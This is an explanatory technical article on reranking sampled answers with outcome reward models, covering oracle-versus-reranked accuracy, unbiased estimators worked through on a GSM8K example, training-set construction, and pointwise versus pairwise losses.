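# Reranking sampled answers with outcome reward models, and how close it comes to oracle selection

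## The three accuracies being compared

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a machine-learning model that reads a complete answer to a problem and scores how likely its final result is to be correct. It is trained on attempts at other problems, each labeled right or wrong. A language model, called the generator, writes the answers. It chooses its words partly at random, so if it answers the same question many times, it will often produce some right answers and some wrong ones. In best-of-N selection, also called reranking, the generator writes N answers (the candidate pool), the ORM scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Writing N answers takes roughly N times as much computation as writing one, so the value of the method depends on how much more often the returned answer is right.

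In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) applied the method to GSM8K, their set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems. One problem asks how much Jeff gets if he and Brad divide 100 dollars and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The reference solution included with the problem gives Brad 20 dollars and Jeff 80. The team's largest generator, with 175 billion parameters, answered 100 on a single try. A generator and ORM with 6 billion parameters each returned 400. The largest generator returned 80 when paired with a large ORM.

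Suppose a generator writes ten answers to this problem and an ORM ranks them as follows, with the highest score at rank 1. This invented example is enough to define the three accuracies.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 400 | **80** | 100 | 100 | 400 | 25 | **80** | 100 | 400 | 100 |

Single-sample accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that one answer drawn without reranking is correct. Here it is 0.20, because two of the ten answers are correct.

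Reranked accuracy, or best@N, is the share of problems on which the ORM's choice is correct. For a single problem, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) defines it as the probability that the highest-scoring of N answers drawn independently from the generator is correct. If the ORM chooses from all ten answers above, it returns 400, which is wrong.

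Oracle accuracy, also called pass@N or coverage, is the share of problems on which at least one of the N candidates is correct. It is the accuracy of a perfect chooser, the oracle, which returns a correct candidate whenever the pool contains one. Here the oracle returns 80 and succeeds. No method that only picks from the pool can do better. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, point out that this ceiling holds for each problem and doesn't require the candidates to be independent. The selection gap is the difference between the oracle's accuracy and the ORM's on the same pool.

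The names for these accuracies vary between papers. Cobbe and colleagues write test@N where most later authors write pass@N, and some authors write best-of-k or acc@k for reranked accuracy.

Majority voting, or self-consistency, is the usual baseline for a reranker because it needs no trained scorer. It returns the most common final answer in the pool. In the example, that answer is 100, with four votes against two for 80, so voting fails as well. Unlike voting, an ORM can in principle select a correct answer that only a minority of candidates reach, but an ORM that does no better than voting was not worth training. Voting also needs final answers that a program can match against each other. Numbers can be matched this way, but two correct programs seldom have the same text, so *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) treats majority voting as unusable for code generation.

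A gain of five points means one thing when the oracle stands six points above a single answer and another when it stands forty points above. The share of the gain recovered puts the three accuracies into one number:

share recovered = (reranked − single-sample) / (oracle − single-sample)

Random selection scores 0% and the oracle scores 100%, provided that the single-sample figure is the average over the pool. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, calls the same ratio recovery and shows why correlation with reference scores cannot replace it. Landesberg used a general-purpose language model, not specially trained to score replies, to choose among four chatbot replies to each of 5,000 prompts. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across the whole dataset, which many teams would accept, but it recovered only 21.0%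 of the possible gain. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good replies in general, which does not help choose between four replies to the same prompt.

The comparison with an oracle is older than today's language models. It comes from work on n-best lists, in which a system outputs its n most probable analyses and a second model reorders them. *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking* (Charniak and Johnson, 2005) did this for parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The parser's first choice had an f-score (a measure of how well its phrases match a human annotator's) of 89.7. The reranker, choosing from up to 50 parses, reached 91.0, and an oracle choosing from the same lists would have reached 96.8, so the reranker recovered about 18% of the possible gain. A perfect choice between only the top two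 parses would have scored 91.4, more than the reranker achieved with up to 50. Researchers in statistical machine translation reranked n-best lists similarly. With large language models, the list became a random sample. Cobbe and colleagues cite a 2020 system by Nichols and co-workers that sampled continuations of a story and ranked them with a model trained on human preferences, and a 2021 system by Shen and co-workers that did the same for maths problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported all three accuracies on 164 programming problems. The generator solved 37.7% with one sample. Taking 100 samples and choosing the one to which the generator itself gave the highest average log-probability per token raised this to 44.5%. An oracle would have solved 77.5%, so this method recovered 17% of the possible gain without a trained scorer.

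### Estimating the accuracies from one scored pool

Measuring best@N from a single draw of N candidates per problem gives a noisy estimate. The ORM chooses one candidate, so each problem contributes a single 0 or 1, and the share of successes changes noticeably from one run to the next. Earlier work repeated this several times and averaged the results, which Hosseini and colleagues criticise as needing a lot of computation and still being prone to high variance. It is better to draw a larger number n of candidates once, score them all, and calculate the average result over every possible subset of N. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero when b is larger than a.

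For the oracle, let c be the number of correct candidates among the n. A subset fails only if all its members come from the n − c wrong ones, so

pass@N = 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator, with n = 200 and N up to 100. They warned against computing 1 − (1 − p)^N from the observed single-sample accuracy p. With p = 0.20 and N = 5, that calculation gives 0.67, while the subset formula gives 0.78. It is too low on average because (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p, so sampling noise in p inflates the estimated failure rate. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the subset formula is unbiased and that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than N, so 50 samples cannot give an unbiased estimate of pass@100.

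The factorials in the formula become enormous for large pools. Programs avoid them by computing the failure probability as the product of (1 − N/j) for j from n − c + 1 to n. In the example, this product is (1 − 5/9)(1 − 5/10) ≈ 0.22, so the oracle's accuracy is again 0.78.

For the reranker the ranks matter too. Sort the n candidates by score, best first. The candidate at rank i wins a subset exactly when it belongs to the subset and the other N − 1 members all stand below it, and n − i candidates stand below it. So

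best@N = the sum of C(n − i, N − 1) / C(n, N) over the ranks i that correct candidates hold

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gives the formula with this derivation, and Hosseini and colleagues give an equivalent one that counts ranks from zero. The formula gives the expected result in two special cases. At N = 1, every correct candidate contributes 1/n, so best@1 equals pass@1. If the ORM ranks all c correct candidates at the top, the sum equals pass@N.

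Jeff's problem has n = 10 and correct candidates at ranks 2 and 7. With N = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible pools. The reranker selects the candidate at rank 2 in C(8, 4) = 70 of them. It never selects the candidate at rank 7, because the other four candidates in the pool would all have to rank lower and only three do. Reranked accuracy is therefore 70/252, or 0.28. C(8, 5) = 56 pools contain no correct answer, so the oracle succeeds in the other 196, for an accuracy of 0.78. The selection gap is 0.50. Reranking adds 0.08 to the single-sample accuracy of 0.20, which is about 13% of the possible gain of 0.58.

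That gap amounts to 126 pools in which a correct answer was present but the ORM chose a wrong one. In 91 of them, it chose the same candidate, the answer of 400 at rank 1. If the ORM had ranked the first two candidates in the opposite order, reranked accuracy would have been 0.50 and the share recovered 52%. Best-of-N uses only the top-ranked candidate, so a wrong answer ranked first lowers accuracy more than any misordering further down.

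The same ten scored answers yield an estimate for every N up to ten:

| N | Single-sample | Reranked | Oracle | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 13% |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.98 | −3% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −25% |

A share recovered means little without its N. It can also be negative, when the ORM does worse than a random pick. The bottom row shows a limit of the method. When N = n, only one subset exists, so the estimate for a problem can only be 0 or 1. Researchers therefore draw more candidates than the largest N they report. Hosseini and colleagues drew 128 per problem to estimate best@64.

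For a whole dataset, the evaluator first averages each accuracy over the problems, then calculates the share recovered from those averages. The order matters because the share is undefined for any problem whose candidates are all right or all wrong. The oracle and the single sample then have the same accuracy, so the denominator is zero.

The reranking formula assumes that no two candidates have the same score. If the system breaks ties at random, each member of a tied group should get the group's average correctness. If the top two candidates in the example had tied, each would count as half correct and best@5 would be 0.39. The formula also assumes that a candidate's score depends on that candidate alone. A scorer that compares candidates with one another may rank them differently in different subsets, so it has to run again on each subset. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026)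 applies the formula's averaging over subsets to image generators, where a picker chooses among pictures.

The ORM's own scores cannot replace the check against the reference solution. An ORM may give its chosen answers an average probability of 0.9 when far fewer than 90% of them are correct, because choosing the highest score favours candidates whose scores are too high by chance. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, study this effect for a judge that scores each candidate several times, and warn that the scores used to select the winner can overstate its expected reward.

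### Which single answer to compare with

Single-sample accuracy can mean either the accuracy of a single answer generated at temperature 0 or the average accuracy of the candidates in the pool, c/n, and the choice changes the reported gain. The formulas above use c/n. Temperature controls how random the generator's word choices are. At temperature 0, the generator always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so repeated runs give essentially the same answer. The pool needs varied answers, so its candidates are sampled at a higher temperature.

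Cobbe and colleagues used temperature 0 for one sample and 0.7 for 100 because those settings gave the best results. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best at 0.2 with one sample and at 0.8 with 100. A pool drawn at the temperature that suits a large N therefore tends to have a lower average accuracy than the same generator achieves with a single answer at its best temperature. Using that lower average as the baseline makes the gain larger. It also increases the share recovered whenever the reranker falls short of the oracle.

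*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent that repairs faults in real software projects. The agent solved 20.6% of 500 tasks on its first attempt. Choosing among 16 attempts with an ORM raised this to 32.0%, and an oracle would have raised it to 42.8%, so the ORM gained 11.4 points and recovered 51% of the oracle's gain. But the first attempt ran at temperature 0 and the other fifteen at 0.5, so the 20.6% is not a pool average. If the attempts at 0.5 had averaged 18%, for example, measuring from that figure would have given the same ORM a gain of 14 points and a recovery of 56%.

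Comparing against the pool average isolates the scorer's contribution, because the pool average is the expected accuracy of a random choice from the same candidates. The temperature-0 answer is closer to what a user would get without reranking, and it is the fairer baseline for deciding whether to sample N answers. Charniak and Johnson's 89.7 is a baseline of this second kind, since it is the score of the parser's single most probable output.

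Some papers use the first candidate in the pool instead. This gives an unbiased but much noisier estimate of the pool average when the candidates are independent draws at the same temperature. Tomihari and Ichikawa do this on 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. One of their generators scores 73.33% with its first candidate and 76.67% after a language model chooses among three, a difference of one problem.

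## Building the training set from reference solutions and sampled attempts

An ORM learns from examples of right and wrong answers, but most datasets contain only right ones. GSM8K, for example, has one worked solution for each of its roughly 7,500 training problems and no failed attempts. The generator can supply failures by attempting the training problems. The reference solutions can be used to train the generator to write solutions, as an answer key for automatically grading its attempts, and as correct examples in the ORM's training set.

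Training the ORM on the reference solutions is optional. If people wrote all the correct examples and a language model wrote all the incorrect ones, the ORM can separate the two by style without learning anything about correctness.

### The recipe of Cobbe and colleagues

Cobbe and colleagues, who call their ORM a verifier, used the references to teach the generator and to mark its attempts:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on the reference solutions for two epochs (two passes through the training set). The result is the generator.
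2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem from the generator, and label each one correct or incorrect according to its final answer.
3. Train the verifier on the labeled solutions for one epoch.

With 7,500 problems, this yields about 750,000 solutions, labeled without anyone having to read them. If Jeff's problem were in the training set, every attempt ending in 80 would be labeled correct and every other attempt incorrect.

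The label depends only on the final answer, but training the generator still requires the worked steps in the references. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to write only the final answer, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

In this design, the same generator writes both the correct and the incorrect examples, so an attempt's style reveals little about its label. The examples are also on-policy, meaning they come from the generator whose answers the verifier will later rank, so the verifier trains on the kinds of mistake it will encounter. The verifier also trains on the references, without correctness labels, so that it keeps learning to predict the text of good solutions while it learns to judge solutions. The team mixed in an equal amount of reference text, which meant repeating each reference 100 times.

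### Stopping the generator early

Cobbe and colleagues chose to train the generator for only two epochs after tracking a 6-billion-parameter model over 100 epochs. The model's accuracy with one answer per problem improved almost throughout, but its oracle accuracy with 100 answers peaked within the first few epochs and then declined. They attribute the decline to overconfidence. A generator trained repeatedly on the same solutions concentrates its probability on a few ways of answering, so its 100 samples are less varied.

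This loss of variety lowers the best accuracy any reranker can reach, and it also makes the training set less useful. If the 100 attempts at a problem are nearly identical, they will usually be all correct or all incorrect, so the verifier will rarely be trained on both a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The generator could also memorise solutions, because it is sampled on the same problems it was trained on. After long training it could reproduce those solutions, and its attempts would no longer resemble what it writes for a new problem. Cobbe and colleagues kept the generator and verifier as separate models to limit the generator's training and prevent overfitting.

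The team's reported gain over a single answer does not measure the scorer's contribution alone, because the single-answer baseline comes from a model trained for 20 epochs, while the candidates come from one stopped after two.

Jie, Luong and colleagues (2023) made a similar choice in *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving*. They fine-tuned their generators for 40 epochs but sampled the reward model's training solutions, 100 per question, from the version saved after the second epoch. They cite Cobbe and colleagues' finding that early versions give more varied solutions. The reward model started from the most accurate version of the generator and trained for three epochs. The test candidates also came from the fully trained generator, so Jie and colleagues gained variety by using training samples that were not strictly on-policy.

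Their work also shows that final answers are enough to start building a training set. Their three maths datasets did not contain solutions written as short programs, so they wrote 20 by hand for each style of program and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to write the rest, showing it the five most similar finished examples each time. They ran each program and kept those whose output matched the dataset's answer. After three to five rounds, they corrected the remaining failures by hand. They later trained the generator on these solutions.

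### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A program that compares only final answers will sometimes mark a flawed solution as correct. Suppose an attempt at Jeff's problem calculates 4 × 5 = 20 and concludes that Jeff gets 100 − 20 = 80 dollars. Nothing in the problem justifies multiplying 4 by 5, but the answer matches the reference, so the attempt enters the training set labeled as correct, which makes it a label false positive.

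Training an ORM on this attempt teaches it to reward a kind of reasoning that will usually give a wrong answer on other problems. Returning the attempt itself wouldn't lower measured accuracy, because evaluators usually judge reranked answers by the final answer too. Lucky matches are more common when there are few possible answers. MathQA, one of the datasets that Jie and colleagues used, is multiple choice with five options, so a random guess is right 20% of the time.

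A verifier trained on final-answer labels doesn't always learn to accept bad reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues show a test solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty explanation. Their verifier gives it a low score, which counts as an error when solutions are graded by final answer. They picked the example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The answer key can be wrong too. For GSM8K, the team asked contractors to solve every problem again, then repaired or discarded those with conflicting answers. A further check on a smaller subset still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems. If that rate holds across the training set, about 130 problems have a faulty or ambiguous key. Because a faulty key can mislabel all 100 attempts at a problem, roughly 13,000 labels could be wrong.

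### Using the references as positive examples

Reference solutions are attractive as positive examples because a solution that one person has written and others have checked is less likely to be right by luck. *Generate & Rank* (Shen et al., 2021) uses a single model to write and rank solutions to maths problems, each a bare expression such as 100 ÷ 5 × 4. The reference expression joins the training set as a positive. The model's own expressions and altered copies of the reference are also added, as positives if they evaluate to the right result and as negatives if they don't.

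A simpler design needs no answer key. It labels every reference as positive and every sample as negative, then trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell them apart. The discriminator's score is the reward. Researchers developed this approach for tasks such as essay writing or medical advice, where good examples exist but no program can grade an attempt. It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. In this literature the references are called expert demonstrations, and the expert is often a stronger language model.

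A discriminator of this kind may learn who wrote an answer and not whether the answer is right. A formula in Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, makes the worry precise. For an answer y to a given problem, an ideal discriminator would output

D(y) = p_expert(y) / (p_expert(y) + p_generator(y))

where the two terms are the probabilities that the expert and the generator would write y. Correctness does not appear in the formula and can enter only through the expert's habits. An expert who never makes a mistake has zero probability of writing a wrong answer, so every wrong answer scores zero, which is exactly what a reranker needs. But the expert is also very unlikely to write a correct answer in the generator's phrasing, so that answer scores close to zero as well. At test time, every candidate is in the generator's phrasing. The discriminator has to separate right from wrong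 within a group that its training labeled as uniformly bad.

The labels also get worse as the generator improves, because the share of negatives that are correct answers equals the generator's accuracy. As accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, that share rises from a fifth to four-fifths. If the generator wrote exactly like the expert, D would equal 1/2 for every answer and the ranking would be random. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) ran into this problem in *Escaping the Verifier* when they trained a generator and a discriminator together. Near the optimum the discriminator can only guess, and training became unstable.

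In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) tested how well discriminators recognise an author and how well they choose a good answer. GPT-5.1 served as the expert, writing chatbot replies for adults and for children. For each audience, they trained a discriminator to distinguish these replies from those of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model. On new prompts, the discriminators scored a random expert reply above a random GPT-OSS reply 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. The same discriminators then chose among 16 GPT-OSS replies. A judge model preferred the chosen reply to a randomly picked one in 58.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, where chance would give 50%. For adults the figure was 54.1%, which could be due to chance.

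This supports the objection, though not conclusively. Wiliński and colleagues point out that distinguishing between two sources is a different task from comparing replies from one source, but they also found that the 16 candidates were often very similar. If the candidates were that similar, even perfect selection would have gained little. An oracle score for the same pools would help separate these explanations.

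### Making authorship useless as a clue

The remedies all try to stop the discriminator from relying on style. Sun and van der Schaar fine-tune the generator on the demonstrations, then use the fine-tuned model's samples as positives instead of the demonstrations, and the original model's samples as negatives. The positives and negatives then come from closely related models. But nobody has checked the positives, so the discriminator learns what fine-tuning changed, which may or may not be correctness.

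Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the expert's solutions as positives, along with any generated solution whose final answer matches the expert's. Their negatives are the generated solutions whose answers don't match, plus copies of the expert's solutions with errors inserted. They describe the method as free of an external verifier, but comparing final answers with the expert's is the same operation as marking with an answer key, so in effect they label generated solutions as Cobbe and colleagues do.

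Their experiments suggest that the resulting scorer does more than recognise who wrote a solution. Its top choice from 16 solutions beat a random choice from the same pool in 26 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and training variant. Scorers built on two other language models also improved the selection of solutions written by Qwen2.5-7B in all 18 pairings tested, although Qwen2.5-7B had not written their training samples.

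In a further test, Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator partway through correct solutions and left the final answer alone, making each solution an artificial label false positive. With one of the scorers, the sharpest drop in score came within one token of the change in 65.8% of cases, against about 12% by chance. Neither authorship nor the final answer can explain that drop, since both were held constant. However, the scorer's training had included corrupted solutions, so it may be worse at finding natural errors.

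Cai and colleagues instead gave the discriminator the expert's answer and the generator's answer to the same problem, and trained it to identify the expert's or declare a tie. A tie earns partial reward, which gives the discriminator a sensible option when the two answers are equally good. A generator trained this way on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four integers to make 24, did nearly as well as one trained with a program that checks answers. Training a generator to imitate an expert can therefore provide a good deal of information about correctness. The method does not transfer directly to reranking, because a new problem comes with no expert answer and the discriminator would have to compare candidates with one another.

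Wiliński and colleagues give the discriminator only eight named features of a reply, including ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the topics covered and the length, and never the text itself. This removes most stylistic clues and lets a person inspect what the score rewards. Some shortcuts remain, since length alone can distinguish two authors. When they use the score to train a generator, they refit the discriminator on the generator's recent replies so that it doesn't keep rewarding differences that have disappeared.

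*Right in the Right Way* (2026) deliberately trains a discriminator to tell human-written fixes from a model's. The aim is to make the model fix bugs with small local edits, as human programmers do, instead of the large rewrites that ordinary training produced. The discriminator's score counts only if a verifier finds that the fix works, so human-like style can't make up for a wrong answer, and the discriminator needs to train only on correct outputs.

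### Which attempts to collect, and how many

Cobbe and colleagues found that verifiers did not help when the training set had few problems. A verifier that sees 100 attempts at each of a few problems can memorise the correct answers, and they believe it does this faster than it learns what good reasoning looks like. Adding new problems, rather than more attempts at the same ones, makes memorising less effective. Larger verifiers needed fewer problems before they began to help.

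Easy problems can also dominate the training set. When Pan and colleagues sampled repeatedly from a software agent, most of the successes came from a few easy tasks. For one of their ORMs, they kept at most two successes per task and an equal number of failures overall. Without such a limit, an ORM can do well in training by recognising easy tasks rather than good attempts. They tested such limits only on the agent's own training data. The agent did about as well when trained on 62 attempts chosen under the two-per-task limit as when trained on all 172 (9.7% of tasks solved against 9.3%).

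In software, the reference solution is usually a patch, a code change made by a human programmer, and automated tests check the answers. Pan and colleagues used the human patches to check the tests, accepting a task only if its patch passed more tests than the original code. The patches were less useful for training the agent, because a finished patch doesn't show the searching, editing and testing that an agent has to do. The agent learned instead from successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 491 of about 6,000 attempts succeeded.

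Tests make imperfect labels too. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) note in *SWE-RM* that tests taken from real projects are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the reported fault, so they can fail a good fix. Tests with gaps in their coverage can also pass a bad fix, which produces a false positive label.

Because successes are scarce, it matters whether an ORM can learn from other models' attempts. Pan and colleagues had 443 usable successes from the commercial models and 875 from their own fine-tuned agent. They added an equal number of failures from each source, for a total of 2,636 attempts. With eight candidates per task, an ORM trained on this mixture raised accuracy from 20.6% to about 27%, or about 37% of the possible gain, given that the oracle reached 37.8%. Training only on the commercial models' attempts gave about 22%, or about 8% of the possible gain. Training only on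 the agent's own attempts gave a moderate improvement. Part of the mixture's advantage may come from its size, because the commercial models supplied only a third of its successes.

The agent's own successes were useful for training the ORM, but when Pan and colleagues added them to the agent's training data, the agent's accuracy on a related set of tasks fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

Shum and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, and found much smaller differences. Each ORM chose among 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks:

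| Source of the training attempts | Flash, best@32 | Max, best@32 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent being reranked | 58.6% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.2% | 70.6% |
| Both | 59.6% | 70.2% |

Each task counts for 0.2 points, so the largest difference in either column is seven tasks, too few to show that any source is better for reranking. The mixture was better at separating successes from failures across all tasks, which matters more when the ORM's score is used to train an agent. Attempts from the SWE-rebench collection alone gave the same best@32 as attempts from three collections. The two teams' results would be consistent if other models' attempts are a poor substitute only when data is scarce or the models behave very differently, but neither team tested this.

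The amount of data had a clearer effect. Shum and colleagues trained ORMs on between 500 and 100,000 attempts. Accuracy generally kept rising with the number of candidates when the ORM was trained on more than 20,000 attempts, but could fall when it was trained on fewer than 5,000. They suggest that a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one unlike anything in the training data, and that the ORM will choose it if it mistakenly gives it the highest score. Accuracy gains flattened after about 25,000 training attempts, although larger training sets continued to make the scores more reliable as probabilities.

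The 5,000 mark is not a general threshold, since Pan and colleagues had only 2,636 attempts and their ORM's results kept improving up to 16 candidates from their own agent. But when Shum and colleagues applied that ORM to 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, it reached 65.4%, below the 67.0% the agent achieved with one attempt. This may be because the ORM was not trained on that agent's attempts, or because the attempts were too long. Pan and colleagues trained on attempts of up to 32,000 tokens, and in one of Shum and colleagues' tests only 12.5% of attempts fitted within that limit.

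Shum and colleagues also held the total amount of data fixed and varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts. Calibration error is the average gap between the ORM's predicted success probability and the actual success rate, so lower is better.

| Successes : failures | Flash, best@32 | Max, best@32 | Flash, calibration error | Max, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 62.0% | 71.0% | 0.080 | 0.121 |
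| 1:1 | 60.8% | 70.2% | 0.132 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 61.0% | 69.4% | 0.235 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 61.6% | 71.8% | 0.185 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 60.2% | 70.6% | 0.349 | 0.541 |

They adopted a 2:1 ratio of successes to failures, the highest that their supply of successes allowed. The ratio hardly affects reranking. Accuracy varies by about two points with no consistent trend, and the best result for Max comes from 1:4. Calibration changes far more, probably because an ORM trained on eight failures for every success learns a low success rate, while these agents succeed on more than half of their attempts. Its scores are then too low across the board, but they can still rank the attempts in the same order and so select the same one.

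## What the reward model is trained to predict

Some methods train an ORM to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Others train it only to score correct answers above incorrect ones, which is all best-of-N requires.

### Turning a language model into a scorer

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. It computes the logits from its hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. To score a whole answer, developers often add a scalar head, a small layer that converts the hidden state at the answer's last token into a single number, r. The reward model in *AceMath* (2024), a family of maths models, has such a head. The sigmoid function, σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^−r), then converts r into a value between 0 and 1.

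Cobbe and colleagues used an even smaller head. They reserved one special token and learned two numbers, one to scale its logit and one to shift it. The other logits can still predict text, so the verifier can keep training as a language model. Starting the verifier from the generator's weights worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model.

Other teams add no new layer and simply ask the model a question. The prompt in *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) ends with "Is this solution correct? Answer with Yes or No." Shum and colleagues train their ORM to output the token YES after a successful attempt and NO after a failed one. If l_yes and l_no are the log-probabilities of the two tokens, the score is

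r = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

Suppose that for an answer of 80 to Jeff's problem, the ORM gives YES a probability of 0.54 and NO 0.36, with the other 0.10 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The score is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60. For an answer of 400, it gives YES 0.72 and NO 0.18, so the score is 0.80. The formula is equivalent to σ(l_yes − l_no), so a scalar head with raw outputs of 0.41 and 1.39 would produce the same two scores.

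### Three losses on the same two answers

The correct answer, 80, has the label 1, and the incorrect answer, 400, has the label 0. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which is larger when the model's predictions are further from these labels.

Squared error, (score − label)², is 0.16 for the first answer and 0.64 for the second, an average of 0.40. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label, is −ln 0.60 = 0.51 for the first and −ln 0.20 = 1.61 for the second, an average of 1.06. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more, since it grows without limit as the score of a wrong answer approaches 1. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference. Cross-entropy is still in use. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) describes a verifier trained with it on 16 answers to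 each of about 7,300 competition maths problems.

Both of these losses are pointwise, meaning that each answer contributes separately. The pairwise loss takes a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem:

loss = −ln σ(r_correct − r_incorrect)

Here r is the raw score before the sigmoid. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each item a strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j to p_i/(p_i + p_j). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that writing each strength as e^r turns this probability into σ(r_i − r_j). For Jeff's problem, the difference is 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98, its sigmoid is 0.273, and the loss is 1.30.

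The following table adds two more invented ORMs. ORM A is the one above.

| ORM | Score for 80 | Score for 400 | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Pairwise loss | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.06 | 1.30 | 400 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 400 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.51 | 0.46 | **80** |

ORM C is the only one that returns the correct answer, but it has the worst squared error and cross-entropy because it also gives the incorrect answer, 400, a probability close to 1. It does best only on the pairwise loss.

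Adding the same amount to the raw score of every answer to a problem changes neither the pairwise loss nor the answer returned, so pairwise training does not push an ORM's scores for different problems onto a common scale. Pointwise training does, because expected squared error or cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals the probability that the answer is correct, given the information the ORM can extract from the text.

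A model trained with the pairwise loss still scores one answer at a time. It differs from what the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls a "pairwise reward model", which reads two answers together and picks the better one.

The pairwise loss also takes little extra computation. AceMath's reward model scores each of six answers to a problem once, and the scores are then reused for every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, which gives nine pairs when three of the answers are correct.

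### Does pairwise training choose better answers?

Pointwise training can lower an ORM's loss by teaching it how hard each problem is, which doesn't help it rerank answers to the same problem. Suppose a generator solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. An ORM that recognises only difficulty, and scores every candidate with its problem's success rate, has a cross-entropy of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for one that always outputs 0.5. Both give all the candidates for a problem the same score, so both choose at random and have a pairwise loss of 0.69. Landesberg's judge had a similar weakness.

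Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse this mathematically. They split the reward into a part that depends on the answer and an offset that depends only on the problem, and assume that the scorer can represent the first part but perhaps not the offset. A scorer fitted to the rewards themselves may distort its estimates to accommodate the offset. The offset cancels if the scorer is instead fitted to the difference in reward between two answers to the same problem.

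Taking differences also discards information, and Lee and colleagues show that neither method is always better for linear scorers. In their simulations, pointwise training did better when there was no offset and the data rarely contained two answers to the same problem that differed in the relevant way. Pairwise training became the better method as the offset grew.

An ORM trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers can't learn from a problem whose sampled attempts are all correct or all wrong, because the problem supplies no pairs. *AceMath* and *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) both drop such problems. If a generator solves a problem 95% of the time, eight attempts will all be correct about 66% of the time, but 100 attempts will all be correct less than 1% of the time. Pairwise training therefore needs many attempts per problem to learn from very easy or very hard ones.

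Lee and colleagues found a similar dependence with real language-model output. A small Llama model wrote 1,000 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, which included chat, maths and code. Three existing reward models rated the replies, so the experiment measured agreement with those ratings rather than correctness. The team trained linear scorers on 800 prompts, using either pairwise or pointwise training, and had them choose one of the 1,000 replies to each of the other 200 prompts. Once training used at least 64 rated replies per prompt, the pairwise scorers chose replies with ratings closer to the best available than the pointwise scorers did, under all three reward models. With 512 rated replies per prompt, their shortfall from the best rating was 9.7% to 24.0% smaller.

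There is less evidence about correctness, and much of it concerns process reward models (PRMs), which score each step of a solution. Lee and colleagues trained step scorers to guide a search for solutions to 100 competition problems. With a linear scorer, the search found 16 correct answers after pairwise training and 15 after pointwise training. With a small neural network, it found 13 and 10. Each figure comes from one search run, and the differences are too small to favour either loss. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a PRM accepted 67.3% of incorrect steps after pointwise training and 61.8% after pairwise. But that rate would also fall if the PRM scored every step lower, including correct ones, so the drop does not show that the ranking improved.

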